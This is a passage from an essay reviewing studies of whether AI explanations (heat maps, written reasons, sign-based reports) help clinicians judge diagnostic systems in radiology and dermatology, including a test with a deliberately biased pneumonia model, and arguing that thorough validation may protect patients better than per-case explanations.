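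$$0.81 \times 2.4 - 0.19 \times 2.4 \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

The actual gain was smaller than that. The study therefore provides no evidence that the explanations helped clinicians tell good answers from bad ones. All the clinicians also saw the plain diagnoses before the explanations, so some of the changes may come from practice or from seeing the images again.

Two smaller results suggest that clinicians didn't place the added trust very selectively. In the last phase the system also showed how certain it was, but average trust was 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Among cases where the clinician and the system agreed on the diagnosis, trust was slightly higher when both had chosen the same signs (a correlation of 0.087). This effect is tiny, but it raises a concern about added sentences. A model trained to write them in a radiologist's terms will tend to name the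 signs that a doctor would have chosen anyway, whatever the classifier used.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a clearer benefit. When 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, adding explanations to the system's diagnoses raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, a statistically significant gain of about half an image per dermatologist. The explanations may have improved the dermatologists' judgement or persuaded them to follow a fairly good system more often. Measuring how often dermatologists agreed with the system when it was right and when it was wrong would distinguish the two.

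Heat maps have done no better in a comparable test. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

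### When the system is wrong

People mostly want explanations for the cases where the system fails. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested such cases by deliberately giving clinicians a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

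The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps that marked the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
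|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect or prevented nearly two-thirds of the harm, but they didn't eliminate it.

Clinicians can miss a model's bias even when its explanation shows it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age and presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density suggests old age, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The explanation was roughly faithful in this case, but clinicians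 had to work out for themselves what the highlighted evidence was and why it was a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

Written explanations might have worked better, though Jabbour and colleagues didn't test them. "This score is based on low bone density" would be hard to mistake for a reason to diagnose pneumonia. A text-generating model like the one Gale and colleagues built would never produce that sentence, but it might write "the lungs are clear" beside a high score for pneumonia. That contradiction could also protect a patient, because the sentence would be a second reading of the X-ray that didn't come from the same reasoning as the score.

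*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasoning helps a radiologist find errors in chest X-ray reports drafted by a model called ARIVE. Before drafting a report, ARIVE inspects the image region by region and writes down what it finds. A radiologist checked 100 of its reports against the X-rays, then checked them again two weeks later with the written reasoning available. The radiologist found clinically significant errors in 8 reports the first time, and in the same 8 plus 3 more the second time. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds.

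Three extra reports are weak evidence that the reasoning helped. If it made no difference, and each of these reports was equally likely to be flagged in either session alone, all three would fall in the same session a quarter of the time. The session with the reasoning also always came second, and the radiologist spent longer on each report. The extra time alone could have uncovered errors. No second reader confirmed that the three new errors were real.

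It is also unclear whether ARIVE's written reasoning is faithful. The reasoning fully supported 95.8% of the statements in the final reports, which makes it easy to trace where a statement came from. But to show that the reasoning produced the report, the researchers would have to alter the reasoning and see whether the report changed. The reasoning and the report can also disagree. When the researchers trained a version that reasoned in text alone, without examining separate regions, the agreement between its reasoning and its reports was 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.894 for the version that examined them. The researchers also warn that fluent reasoning can make a false finding more believable. In one of their examples, the model wrongly described the heart as mildly enlarged in its reasoning and then repeated the mistake in the report.

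### The case for testing instead of explaining

By 2021, three years after the hip study, its radiologist, Oakden-Rayner, was much more sceptical. That year Oakden-Rayner, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam argued that doctors shouldn't rely on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary, their alternative is to validate models thoroughly on patients from the developers' own hospital and other hospitals, which can show whether a model is reliable without the problems that explanations bring.

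Confirmation bias is the main problem when clinicians must guess what an explanation means. Suppose a system diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist finds an irregular streak there and concludes that the system used it too, but the system may have responded to a ruler in the same area. Chanda and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what an explanation shows and what the reader must guess.

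The 2018 paper's sentences name the finding instead of pointing at a region, but they don't close this gap, because the name comes from the radiologist's labels and not from the decision. The sentence writer now makes the guess that the reader made before. A doctor who reads "displaced" and sees displacement on the X-ray will feel that they have confirmed the system's reasoning, though they have confirmed only its description. According to both the 2018 paper and the 2021 argument, an explanation can satisfy doctors without being faithful. They differ over whether that satisfaction is a good enough reason to provide one.

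Chanda and colleagues accept the need for validation but reply that clinicians also need grounds for trusting a particular answer, which they think a system can provide by naming and locating the signs its diagnosis depends on. Their design makes the last step faithful, because the system does count the signs. It is still unclear whether the system recognises each sign for the right reason, and the trust it produced did not depend on how certain the system was.

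Another possible reply is that validation yields averages, while a doctor treats one patient. The hip detector's excellent AUC does not show that it is reliable for a patient with Paget's disease. But a review of errors, which is a form of validation, revealed its trouble with abnormal bone. The auditors also used heat maps to look for patterns across many images, so explanations can help people audit a model even if they are unreliable guides to a single case.

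A developer who compared the biased pneumonia model's predictions with the true diagnoses of patients over 80 would have seen immediately that it predicted pneumonia for nearly all of them. Clinicians who saw its heat maps often didn't notice the bias. Detailed testing is therefore better protection than heat maps against faults that someone has thought to look for.

For the rest, an added sentence might still help if hospitals presented it as a separate description of the image, not as the classifier's reason. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians a classifier with known faults and adding descriptions, reasons or neither at random. They would need to count how often clinicians accept the classifier's wrong answers, because clinicians can become more confident and satisfied while accepting more of them.
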